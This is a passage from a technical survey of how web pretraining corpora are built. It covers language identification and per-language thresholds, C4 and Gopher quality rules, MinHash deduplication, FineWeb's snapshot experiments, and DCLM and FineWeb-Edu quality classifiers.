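| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 |

Every identifier scored lower on web text, and GlotLID's score fell by 28 points. CLD2, an older tool from Google, has the highest CommonLID score but covers far fewer languages than GlotLID. If unsupported languages count as zero, GlotLID leads 60.4 to 49.5. On 76 languages that both cover, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 84.7 across all test sets combined.

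A large language model would not have solved the problem. GPT-5, the best of four OpenAI models the team tested, scored 91.8 on a sample of those 76 languages, compared with 93.5 for GlotLID. On a set of African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6. GPT-5 also needs far more computing.

Some of the drop on CommonLID reflects the labels, not real mistakes. For example, the set uses both "Arabic" and "Standard Arabic", and an identifier can't match both. It also tests single lines, which are harder to identify than the whole documents that most pipelines label. Other features make the test too easy. The team used existing identifiers to choose pages for the volunteers, because finding rare languages in a random sample would have taken far too long, so the test lacks text that all of these identifiers miss. Unlike the web, it also has more lines in Uzbek than in English, and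 precision for rare languages would be much lower in a real crawl.

In the combined tests, GlotLID's average false-positive rate over 1,351 languages was 0.006%. At that rate and with 95% recall, if a language accounted for 1 page in 100,000, only about 14% of the pages labeled as that language would be in it.

### Thresholds for each language

FineWeb2 uses GlotLID, partly for its coverage and partly because it has labels for garbled text and unsupported scripts, which would otherwise end up in some language's corpus. To test this choice, Penedo and colleagues trained two models for each of nine languages, one on the pages GlotLID selected and one on the pages the 176-language fastText identifier selected. The models trained on GlotLID's selection did better in the languages with the most text and slightly worse in those with less. They accepted this loss to cover more languages.

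Earlier multilingual corpora used one threshold for every language, 0.5 in CC-100 and 0.7 in mC4. But an identifier is naturally less confident about a language with a close relative, because it divides the probability between the two. FineWeb2 therefore sets each threshold from the scores of all the pages with that label:

*threshold = median score − standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9*

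This formula gives a threshold of 0.9 for Russian and 0.3 for Swahili. The team chose it after testing several thresholds per language to see which scored best, training models of 1.46 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens each. The table shows eight of the nine languages. The scores are averages on a scale where guessing gives 0.

| Language | Score with no threshold | Best score | Threshold that gave it | Share of text removed | Threshold from the formula |
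|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 14.9 | 16.1 | 0.90 | 5% | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 14.4 | 15.1 | 0.90 | 25% | 0.74 |
| French | 10.1 | 11.2 | 0.93 | 20% | 0.82 |
| Hindi | 9.7 | 9.8 | 0.48 | 5% | 0.68 |
| Russian | 12.0 | 12.7 | 0.92 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Swahili | 8.8 | 11.6 | 0.54 | 70% | 0.30 |
| Thai | 6.8 | 6.9 | 0.96 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 10.9 | 11.5 | 0.87 | 10% | 0.88 |

Most of these gains are too small to trust. In Turkish, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.72 removed only another 1% of the text, yet the score fell from 10.3 to 9.3, so chance alone can apparently move a score by a point. Picking the best of several runs also favours lucky ones. The gain is clearest in Swahili, where the three strictest thresholds all gave scores of at least 10.9 and none of the looser ones gave a score above 9.7. Strict filtering probably helps there because so much of the text labelled as Swahili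 isn't Swahili.

The formula gives a threshold in or near the best range for most languages, as expected, since the team designed it after seeing these results. For Chinese and Hindi, the threshold falls outside that range. In Hindi it removes about a fifth of the text, and the nearest threshold the team tested scored slightly worse than using no threshold.

### Wordlists for rare languages

A threshold can't fix a language's corpus when almost all of it is false positives. Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers, at first received 2 terabytes of text, not much less than the 2.4 terabytes of Mandarin in the finished FineWeb2. Most of it was English and German. The stop-word filter should have removed it, but the stop-word list contained English words because it came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often paste in English articles to translate later. With a list from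 a cleaned copy of that Wikipedia, the filter removed more than 99% of the text.

For other contaminated languages, FineWeb2 adds a wordlist filter, an idea that Caswell and colleagues had proposed. The list for each language contains words that appear in that language more than 85% of the time in a large collection of labelled texts. A page with none of these words is probably in the wrong corpus.

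The team first used the lists to measure contamination, defined as the share of a corpus's pages with no listed words. This share was 10% or less in about two-thirds of 1,900 languages. FineWeb2 applies no wordlist to those languages or to languages with plenty of text.

The lists are too strict for languages like Nigerian Pidgin, which shares most of its vocabulary with English. FineWeb2 therefore keeps a rejected page if its address contains a term linked to the language, such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng". This saves pages in Pidgin, but it could also let in ordinary English from Nigerian sites.

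Native speakers checked 2,000 random pages in each of three languages. Recall here is the share of correct pages already in the corpus that the filter kept, so it doesn't count pages that GlotLID had missed.

| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Recall of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

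The filter worked well for Bavarian. For Gilaki, precision rose thirteenfold, but nearly three-quarters of the remaining pages are in another language. Results for Moroccan Arabic hardly improved, which Penedo and colleagues attribute to poor Moroccan Arabic examples in GlotLID's training data. Requiring several listed words per page would raise precision but lose more genuine text, and someone would have to tune the number for each language. The recall figures for Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic are imprecise because they rest on only 42 and 35 correct pages.

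Even correctly labelled text may come from a narrow range of sources. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Developers often have no other clean text for training a language identifier, so the identifier is probably best at recognising text from similar sources.

### Languages with close relatives

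French-based creoles have about 15 million speakers and share much of their vocabulary with French. GlotCC, a web corpus that relies on GlotLID, contains only 49 pages in Réunion Creole, even though the language has a lively online community. In *KréyoLID* (2025), Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues suggest starting from a list of distinctive words. Their software counts how many different words from the list appear on a page and ignores the page if there are too few.

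In a test on 9,800 French Wikipedia articles mixed with 200 in French Guianese Creole, the software found 197 of the Creole articles with a minimum of one word, but also accepted 1,068 French ones. With a minimum of five words, it found 158 Creole articles and accepted 4 French ones, and with ten it found 118 and accepted no French ones. GlotLID found 91% of the Creole articles, but its training data included some Wikipedia text and it took more than 200 times as long.

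Dent and colleagues then applied the five-word test to both FineWeb2's finished creole corpora and the pages its filters had removed.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | Pages that pass the wordlist test | Removed pages that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 224,400 | 222,800 | 351,000 |
| Mauritian Creole | 20,400 | 7,800 | 6,900 |
| Réunion Creole | 7,900 | 7,400 | 3,500 |
| Lesser Antillean Creole | 1,100 | 900 | 7,400 |

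FineWeb2 removed more Haitian Creole that passes the test than it kept. For Lesser Antillean Creole, the removed pages outnumber the kept ones eight to one. One of the researchers read through the recovered text and found that most of it was in the right language or a closely related one, but didn't publish an exact error rate. GlotLID had given all these pages a creole label, so the losses came from later steps, possibly including the confidence threshold and the rule-based filters. By contrast, most of the Mauritian Creole text that FineWeb2 kept appears to be repetitive noise from commercial sites.

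Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian are so similar that their speakers understand one another. Two large web corpora, FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0, contain no Montenegrin, and they contain more Bosnian than Serbian. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) suspect faulty language identification, because Serbian has more speakers than Bosnian. In their own corpus, they identify the language from a site's national domain where possible, and they find nearly four times as many words in Serbian as in Bosnian. This evidence is indirect, because they compared corpus sizes and didn't check FineWeb2's labels page by page.

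The evidence for rare languages comes from inspecting corpora, not from training models. FineWeb2 tested thresholds in Swahili and Telugu, but not in any language as rare as Gilaki. A model will probably learn little Gilaki from a Gilaki corpus that is mostly in other languages. Many developers repeat text in rare languages to give it more weight, which could make the harm worse because they would mostly be repeating text in the wrong language.

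### Foreign text in English corpora

Identification errors also leave non-English text in corpora that are meant to be English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer estimated that this text made up less than 1% of each corpus they examined, but amounted to hundreds of millions of tokens in the largest ones. They proposed it as an explanation for why models trained only on "English" did surprisingly well in other languages.

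Researchers tested three older English models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, on predicting missing text and labeling parts of speech in about 50 languages. For RoBERTa, the amount of text in a language correlated fairly strongly with performance, at 0.51 to 0.69 depending on the task. Similarity to English correlated less strongly, at 0.26 to 0.35. The correlation with the amount of text was much weaker for BERT and T5, perhaps because both replace many non-Latin characters with a placeholder.

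This correlation is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause. A language with more stray text on English pages may also share more names, loanwords and subjects with English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer point out that the obvious test would be to retrain the models on purely English text, but that nobody can easily produce such text at this scale.

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.35 billion parameters with and without pages that contained two languages, which made up only about 2% of the text. The training data combined 60 billion tokens of English from FineWeb-Edu with 60 billion tokens of French, German or Spanish from FineWeb2. In a further test, they put back only the pages with translations, or only those that switch between languages without translating.

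| Training text | Translation (BLEU) | Answering questions across languages (XQuAD) | The same (MLQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| No mixed pages | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 |
| Only translations put back | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| Only switching pages put back | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 |

BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, fell by more than half without the mixed pages. It fell in all six translation directions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When asked for German, the model trained without mixed pages produced it only 44% of the time and otherwise mostly repeated the English. Adding back the pages with translations, such as theses with abstracts in two languages, recovered most of the loss, although they were only 14% of the mixed pages. The model's other abilities, including common sense and reading comprehension, changed little.

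The experiment shows that a model can learn to work across two languages from separate pages in each, but that translation depends heavily on pages that contain both. It doesn't show how a few stray foreign pages affect an English model, because these models were deliberately trained on billions of tokens of each foreign language. Bilingual pages are among the most likely to fall below a confidence threshold. Those in the experiment had already passed the thresholds of FineWeb and FineWeb2, and a stricter setting might remove more of them. Whether that would noticeably harm translation is untested, and the benchmarks developers normally use to choose a threshold would probably not detect any harm.

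## Rule-based quality filters and deduplication

Once a page has a language label, the pipeline tests its text against fixed rules. Most of the rules in use today come from C4 or from MassiveText, the corpus that DeepMind built for its Gopher model in 2021. Developers mostly developed these rules by reading samples of web text and looking for features that bad pages share. The rules test only the form of the text, so fluent pages pass even when their content is false.

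### C4's rules for lines and pages

C4 started from WET files, so its rules had to remove menus and error messages as well as bad pages. These are the main rules, as Raffel and colleagues and Penedo and colleagues describe them, with examples of good text that each can remove.

| Rule | Target | Good text it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | menus and buttons | headings, list entries, most lines of a poem |
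| Keep only lines of at least three words | menus and buttons | short replies in a dialogue, such as "I won't." |
| Drop pages with fewer than five sentences | nearly empty pages | brief notices and definitions |
| Drop lines that contain the word "Javascript" | warnings to switch JavaScript on | paragraphs of a JavaScript tutorial |
| Drop lines with phrases such as "cookie policy" | policy notices | an article about privacy law |
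| Drop pages that contain "lorem ipsum" | placeholder text | a history of the phrase |
| Drop pages that contain a curly bracket | stray program code | lessons in Java or C, and many LaTeX formulas |

C4 also applied a word blocklist and removed all but one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once.

On the lentil soup page, the end-punctuation rule would keep both paragraphs but remove the title and every ingredient. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a paper on how corpora represent headings and lists, identifies this rule as the largest single cause of lost structural markup in C4. The curly-bracket rule removes more from the pages it affects, because a single bracket is enough to discard a whole article. FineWeb kept this rule, and its documentation warns that the corpus probably contains little code.

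### Gopher's rules for whole pages

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, dropped whole pages instead of cutting lines. They kept a page only if it met all of these conditions:

- it has between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average length of 3 to 10 characters;
- it has no more than one hash sign, and no more than one ellipsis, for every ten words;
- no more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, and no more than 30% end in an ellipsis;
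- at least 80% of its words contain a letter;
- it contains at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with".

The length limits exclude a page that contains only a haiku or an entire long novel. A table of football results can fail the letter test, and a parts list may contain no stop words. The stop-word test also needs a new word list for each language. German, for example, has several words for "the", so Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2's lists from all words above a certain frequency rather than a fixed number of words per language.

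A second group of rules filters out repetitive pages. Rae and colleagues noted that language models tend to repeat themselves and suspected that repetitive training text was part of the cause. A page fails if more than 30% of its lines or paragraphs are duplicates, or if duplicate lines or paragraphs contain more than 20% of its characters. It also fails if its most common two-word phrase accounts for more than 20% of its characters, a limit that falls to 16% for four-word phrases. For phrases of five to ten words, the limit applies to all repeated phrases of a given length combined, and falls from 15% for five words to 10% for ten.

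These limits catch pages stuffed with search keywords, but they also catch song lyrics. A song with four verses of four lines, each followed by the same four-line refrain, has 32 lines, 12 of which repeat an earlier line. That is 37.5%, so a page of its lyrics fails.

Rae and colleagues tested their pipeline by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on five gigabytes of text from each stage. The rules greatly improved the models' predictions of held-out text, and deduplication improved them further. But the team tested the rules together, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered.

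RefinedWeb added rules for individual lines because trafilatura had left some buttons and counters in the text. Penedo and colleagues removed lines that were mostly capitals, only digits, a counter such as "3 likes", or a single word. They dropped the whole page if these lines held more than 5% of its words. In William Carlos Williams's poem "The Red Wheelbarrow", four of the 16 words stand alone on a line. That is 25%, so the rule would drop a page containing only the poem. A play that prints each speaker's name in capitals on a separate line would lose the names, or the whole page if the speeches are short.

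### FineWeb's test of C4's rules

In 2024, Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, tested C4's rules individually and in combination. Models trained on FineWeb had by then caught up with those trained on RefinedWeb, but models trained on the much older C4 still scored higher on some benchmarks, especially HellaSwag. For the tests, the team took the crawl that C4 came from and applied Gopher's rules and deduplication before adding C4's rules.

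| Rule added | Tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| End punctuation | about 30% | largest gain from a single rule |
| Curly bracket | 2.8% | small gain |
| Word lengths | 4.3% | small gain |
| "Lorem ipsum", "Javascript", policy notices | under 0.5% each | not tested separately |
| All except end punctuation | about 7% | larger gain than end punctuation alone |
| All | not stated | matches C4 |

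The team adopted every rule in the table except end punctuation. This was an easy choice, since the other rules together gave a better score while removing less than a quarter as much text. The ranking may not hold on benchmarks other than HellaSwag, whose passages of ordinary prose may favour a rule that keeps only complete sentences.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

Many pages carry the same article with a different date or footer. A pipeline can find exact copies by comparing one short code per document, but a single changed character gives a different code. Comparing every pair of documents directly would take far too long. FineWeb, like most large corpora, uses a method called MinHash:

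1. **List the word sequences.** The software lists every sequence of five consecutive words in a document. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together.
2. **Shrink the document to 112 numbers.** A hash function turns any sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The software applies 112 such functions to all the sequences and keeps the smallest result from each.
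3. **Split the numbers into 14 groups of 8.**
4. **Look for a matching group.** Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.
5. **Keep one document per cluster.** If A matches C and B matches C, all three form one cluster, even if A and B don't match. The software keeps one at random.

The method works because, for each function, the smallest number in the two documents together is equally likely to come from any of their sequences. The two documents have the same minimum only if that sequence is one they share, which has probability *s*. All eight numbers in a group therefore agree with probability s⁸, and the chance that at least one of the 14 groups agrees is:

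*probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴*

RefinedWeb used 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20, which gives 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

| Similarity | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

RefinedWeb's settings separate duplicates from non-duplicates more sharply near a similarity of 0.75, but they need about 80 times as many hash functions. Penedo and colleagues judged that using fewer hash functions was worth the extra uncertainty near that threshold.

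Similarity falls quickly as words change, because each word belongs to five sequences. If two copies of a 300-word press release differ in one word in the middle, they share 291 of 301 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.97, and will almost certainly match. If ten scattered words differ, they share 246 of 346, and the chance of a match drops to about 61%, even though 97% of the words are the same.

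### The snapshot experiment

Common Crawl revisits pages, so one page may appear in dozens of snapshots. The FineWeb team assumed it should remove these copies too. It worked back from the newest of 96 snapshots to the oldest, removing any document that matched one from a snapshot already processed. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained across all snapshots. A model trained on 350 billion of these tokens scored barely better than one trained on text with no deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

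To find out why, the team looked at one snapshot from late 2013, from which about 31 billion tokens had survived. The team deduplicated the roughly 460 billion removed tokens only against each other, which left 171 billion. It then trained one model on the surviving text and another on the removed text, and the second model did better. When the researchers read samples, they found more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted text in the surviving text.

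The order of processing explains much of this. If a 2013 page was still online years later, deduplication kept a newer copy and removed the 2013 one. The text left from 2013 had no close match in any later snapshot, and pages that soon vanish or keep changing are more often junk. The good pages were still in the corpus, but only once each.

Global deduplication changes the mix of the whole corpus by removing a weighting that happened to favour long-lived pages. Suppose a museum's page stays the same through 50 snapshots, while 50 different spam pages appear in one snapshot each. Before deduplication, the museum's page accounts for half of the 100 documents. Afterwards, it is one document out of 51.

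The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing the last few dozen copies of a page can do harm. They also tried lighter kinds of global deduplication on the 20 trillion tokens, such as keeping one document per web address or one copy of each line. Each method removed 72% to 85% of the tokens and lowered the scores.

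The team acknowledges that a test on 350 billion tokens contains few of the repeats, because it uses less than 2% of the 20-trillion-token corpus. A page with 100 copies in the corpus would appear about twice on average in the test, but about 75 times in a training run of 15 trillion tokens. The tests therefore can't measure how much harm the remaining copies do in a long training run.

Deduplicating each web snapshot separately can leave many copies of the same page across snapshots. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state-media articles that inherits this method from FineWeb. The collection's English part shrank from 79 million articles to 21 million when its developers kept only the latest version for each web address.

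### Thresholds from a failed corpus

The team compared the failed version of the 2013 snapshot with a version of the same crawl that was known to train better models. It calculated more than 50 statistics for both, such as average line length and the share of repeated text. Where the distributions of a statistic differed, it set a threshold at the point where the worse version began to have more documents than the better one. For example, pages on which less than 12% of lines ended in punctuation were much more common in the worse version.

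This gave 16 candidate rules. The team tested each one in its usual way and chose three.

| Drop a page if | Tokens removed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% | 42.85 |
| duplicated lines hold at least 10% of its characters (the paper also gives this limit as 1%) | 12.5% | 42.78 |
| at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters | about 3.5% | 42.65 |

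Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one point. The first rule is a milder form of C4's end-punctuation rule. It removes a third as much text and keeps headings on any page with enough full sentences.

Without its comments, the lentil soup page has 15 lines: a title, 12 ingredients and two paragraphs. Two lines (13%) end in punctuation, just enough to pass the first rule. But the third rule drops the whole page, including the method, because the title and nearly all the ingredients have fewer than 30 characters.

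Deriving rules from data is more systematic than picking them by eye, but the tests were too noisy to rank the candidates reliably. All 16 scored between 42.0 and 42.9. One candidate required an average line length of at least 56 characters and scored 42.12. A version that seems to have applied the same rule to only half the failing pages scored 42.93, the highest score. Because the two corpora differed by about 3% of their tokens, much of the gap between their scores is probably chance. The evidence that the three rules together gave a one-point gain is stronger than the evidence for choosing these three over the others.

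### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

Developers also used quality classifiers to judge whether a rule was removing the right text. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to check a conventional set of filters. These were C4's and Gopher's rules, plus a filter based on how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia and books could predict the text.

These filters removed 24% of all tokens and 18% of the tokens the classifier rated as high-quality, so by the classifier's standard they were only a little better than removing text at random. To see what happened without them, the team compared its jusText model, trained on fully filtered text, with two models trained on less filtered text.

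| Text that the filters applied to | MMLU | Average of nine other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| all of it | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| none of it | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| only text not rated high-quality | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Nvidia chose the third option and no longer applies the rules to high-scoring text in Nemotron-CC. This clearly keeps more tokens. The MMLU score also rose, but that may be only because the mix changed. Judging by the published counts, high-quality text rose from 7.5% of the tokens to about 9%, and the classifier gives higher scores to educational text of the kind MMLU tests. Scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed.

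For *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked each rule by having a model and human reviewers judge samples of what it removed. They dropped five rules, including the stop-word minimum and the limits on bullet points and ellipses. They also halved the minimum length to 25 words and cut the required share of alphabetic characters from 80% to 26%, because the old minimum discarded pages with formulas. They apply none of the rules to pages that a classifier labels as mathematics, science or code.

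The old rules would have kept 32.6% of the documents, and the new ones kept 87.3%. These rates alone don't show that the old rules were wrong, and a model-based filter then removed about a third of what the new rules kept. A training test provides better evidence. The new rules and the model-based filter together kept about twice as much text as rules alone, and models trained on the two sets scored similarly. Mohri and colleagues go further, finding that unfiltered text did best given enough computing power.

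Another approach is to repair a page instead of rejecting it. For FLUX, Gowtham and colleagues compared four sets of filters on the same crawl, using 530-million-parameter models.

| Filters | Tokens after deduplication | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| web address and language only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| plus standard rules for whole pages | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| plus more page rules and removal of bad lines | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
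| FLUX: more line rules, no word blocklist | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

The standard page rules raised the score by 2.5 points but removed 45% of the tokens. FLUX kept some of those tokens and scored even higher. Because it both cut lines and dropped the blocklist, dropping the blocklist may have contributed as much to the gain as cutting lines. As a safeguard similar to RefinedWeb's, FLUX also discards any page that loses more than 5% of its words during cleaning.

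Strict rules are still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, closely followed the DataComp-LM recipe, and its filters, including one for English, removed 84.6% of 252.6 billion documents.

### Removing every copy, then repeating the best

Several recent pipelines have returned to global deduplication. They work around the problem that FineWeb found by removing copies across all snapshots and then deciding which documents to repeat. One reason for the return is the amount of repetition in 2024 corpora. Su and colleagues estimate that only about 1 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are distinct, and 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion.

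*Olmo 3* describes the removal in three stages:

1. **Exact copies.** The team compared one code per document across the whole corpus, which cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.
2. **Near-copies.** MinHash proposed clusters, and the software then calculated the true similarity of the pairs in each cluster, which avoids the chains that MinHash alone can produce. It kept the most recent version, leaving 9.8 billion documents.
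3. **Repeated passages.** The software looked for any passage of at least 500 bytes (about 80 English words) that occurred more than once, and kept at least one copy. This removed 14% of the remaining text, much of it headers and footers.

The team then sorted the documents by topic and quality score and repeated the best ones in the training mix. The team cites earlier evidence that documents with more copies tend to be slightly better, which is consistent with FineWeb's results. Global deduplication removes this signal, and the quality score replaces it.

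*K2-V2* (2025) describes a similar plan for 99 snapshots. Its largest clusters were mostly disclaimers and terms and conditions, so the number of copies is a poor guide to quality for the most-copied pages. FineWeb2 removes copies across all snapshots of each language, but records the size of each cluster so that developers can repeat pages selectively. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) looks for copies across corpora that different teams have cleaned. A page found in several of these corpora has passed several independent filters, which can serve as a sign of quality in languages that lack a good classifier.

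Even a global method may miss copies. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that searching a whole corpus for repeated passages takes a lot of computation, so developers usually split the corpus into parts, and copies in different parts are not compared. Olmo 3 used 57 parts for its third stage, so up to 57 copies of a common footer could remain.

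MinHash also misses pages that share a template but few exact word sequences, such as a salary calculator with one page for each American state. CuraWeb looked for these by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This removed 19% of the documents left after MinHash, and leaving the step out lowered the model's scores.

Embedding-based deduplication risks removing distinct specialist pages, because pages on related subjects also have similar embeddings. GPT-4o classified 37.5% of even the most similar pairs as non-duplicates. CuraWeb therefore drops a page only when it closely resembles several others, which reduced the error rate for those pairs to 28%.

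## Classifiers that score text quality

Rule-based filters and deduplication can keep both a celebrity gossip column and a lesson on photosynthesis. To choose between them, a pipeline needs a definition of quality. Developers have mostly defined quality by choosing a reference set of example texts.

### From Wikipedia to educational value

CCNet, a pipeline from 2019, treats Wikipedia as the standard. It trains a simple language model on Wikipedia, one that predicts each word from the few words before it, and measures how well the model predicts a web page. The measure is called perplexity. For a page of *n* tokens:

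*perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p(token, given the tokens before it))*

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Corpora built with CCNet keep only text with low perplexity, according to the survey of earlier datasets by Penedo and colleagues. This method needs no examples of bad text, but it gives worse scores to anything that doesn't read like an encyclopedia, such as a personal letter or a joke, even if it is well written.

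OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, a score based on other users' votes. Votes are a rough guide to quality, since people also upvote links that are merely funny or outrageous. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used it to filter Common Crawl.

Two teams changed the definition of quality again in 2024. For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues used two sources as examples of good text: answers to instructions from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset, and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate pages for their educational value.

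### The DCLM classifier

The DCLM classifier is a fastText model like the ones that identify languages, but its features are words and word pairs, and it has only two labels. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half from the reference set and half random pages that had passed RefinedWeb's rules. A page's score is the probability that it belongs with the reference set, and the pipeline keeps the top-scoring 10% of pages.

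In a test with 1.4-billion-parameter models, this filter raised the CORE score from 27.5 to 30.2. A perplexity filter raised it to 29.0, and a filter that asked a language model whether each page was useful raised it to 28.6. Keeping only the most linked-to pages lowered the score to 26.1.

The choice of reference set made an even larger difference when the team tested it on 6.9-billion-parameter models.

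| Reference set | Share of pages kept | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 34.7 |

A model of the same size trained on the original RefinedWeb, with no quality classifier, scored 36.9. The comparison is not exact, because the team filtered its own reproduction of RefinedWeb, but it suggests that using a classifier with a poorly chosen reference set can be worse than using no classifier.

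The team then trained a model of about seven billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. It scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points above the previous best model with open training data.

### The FineWeb-Edu classifier

A large language model could rate every page directly, but this would cost far too much for 15 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to imitate its ratings:

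1. **Rate a sample.** Llama 3, in its 70-billion-parameter version, gave 460,000 FineWeb pages a score from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion a page met. The prompt asked about knowledge at grade-school and middle-school level, so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.
2. **Train the imitator.** An embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers. The team fitted a linear formula that predicts Llama 3's score from those numbers, using 410,000 of the pages.
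3. **Filter the corpus.** The classifier scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. The team rounded the scores and kept pages with at least 3.

On the other 50,000 pages, the classifier's keep-or-drop decisions matched Llama 3's with an F1 of 82%. The score does not measure agreement with teachers. The lentil soup page would probably score low even if the cook writes clearly, because recipes are not a school subject.

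Models with 1.71 billion parameters scored 37% on MMLU when trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and 33% when trained on the same amount of FineWeb. On ARC, they scored 57% with FineWeb-Edu and 46% with FineWeb. The team chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge benchmarks and on others such as HellaSwag.

### Ranking by a ratio

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why a DCLM-style classifier doesn't select the web pages most typical of its reference set.

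Let p_ref(x) be the density of document *x* in the reference set, which measures how typical it is of that set, and let p_web(x) be its density on the web. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of documents from each gives *x* this score:

*s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))*

Dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x) gives s = r / (r + 1), where *r* is the ratio p_ref(x) / p_web(x). Ranking pages by score is therefore the same as ranking them by this ratio. Take two documents with invented densities:

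| Document | p_ref | p_web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.91 |

A is four times as typical of the reference set as B, but B scores much higher because text like it is rare on the web. Any cut-off between 0.50 and 0.91 keeps B and drops A. A perplexity filter trained on the same reference set would tend to prefer A because it does not use p_web.

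The formula describes classifiers that separate two collections. It doesn't describe FineWeb-Edu's, which predicts a rating.

### Better test scores, worse predictions of the reference set

In a paper first published in October 2025 and revised in June 2026, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered a large web corpus with five reference sets, tightened each filter step by step, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the filtered text. Accuracy on ARC's easy set generally rose as the filter tightened, except with the filter based on OpenWebMath, which seems to have become too specialised at its strictest setting.

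With four of the five reference sets, models got better at predicting the set as the filter became stricter, but only up to a point, and then got worse. If the filters worked by imitating the reference set, the models should also have kept getting better at predicting it. With OpenOrca, a collection of instruction answers, and with KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Prediction improved steadily only when the reference set was the questions from ARC's easy set.

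This follows from the ratio, because a strict filter removes text like document A, which is common on the web but also appears in reference sets. When the team divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score, stricter filtering steadily improved predictions for the top group and made them much worse for the bottom group. The top group was also closer to the ARC questions in an embedding space. So the classifier mainly removes bad web text, and the remaining text is skewed towards the benchmarks.

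Importance sampling, by contrast, selects web pages to make the corpus as a whole match the make-up of the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on the pages it selected predicted OpenOrca text better than models trained on the classifier's selection, but were less accurate on ARC.

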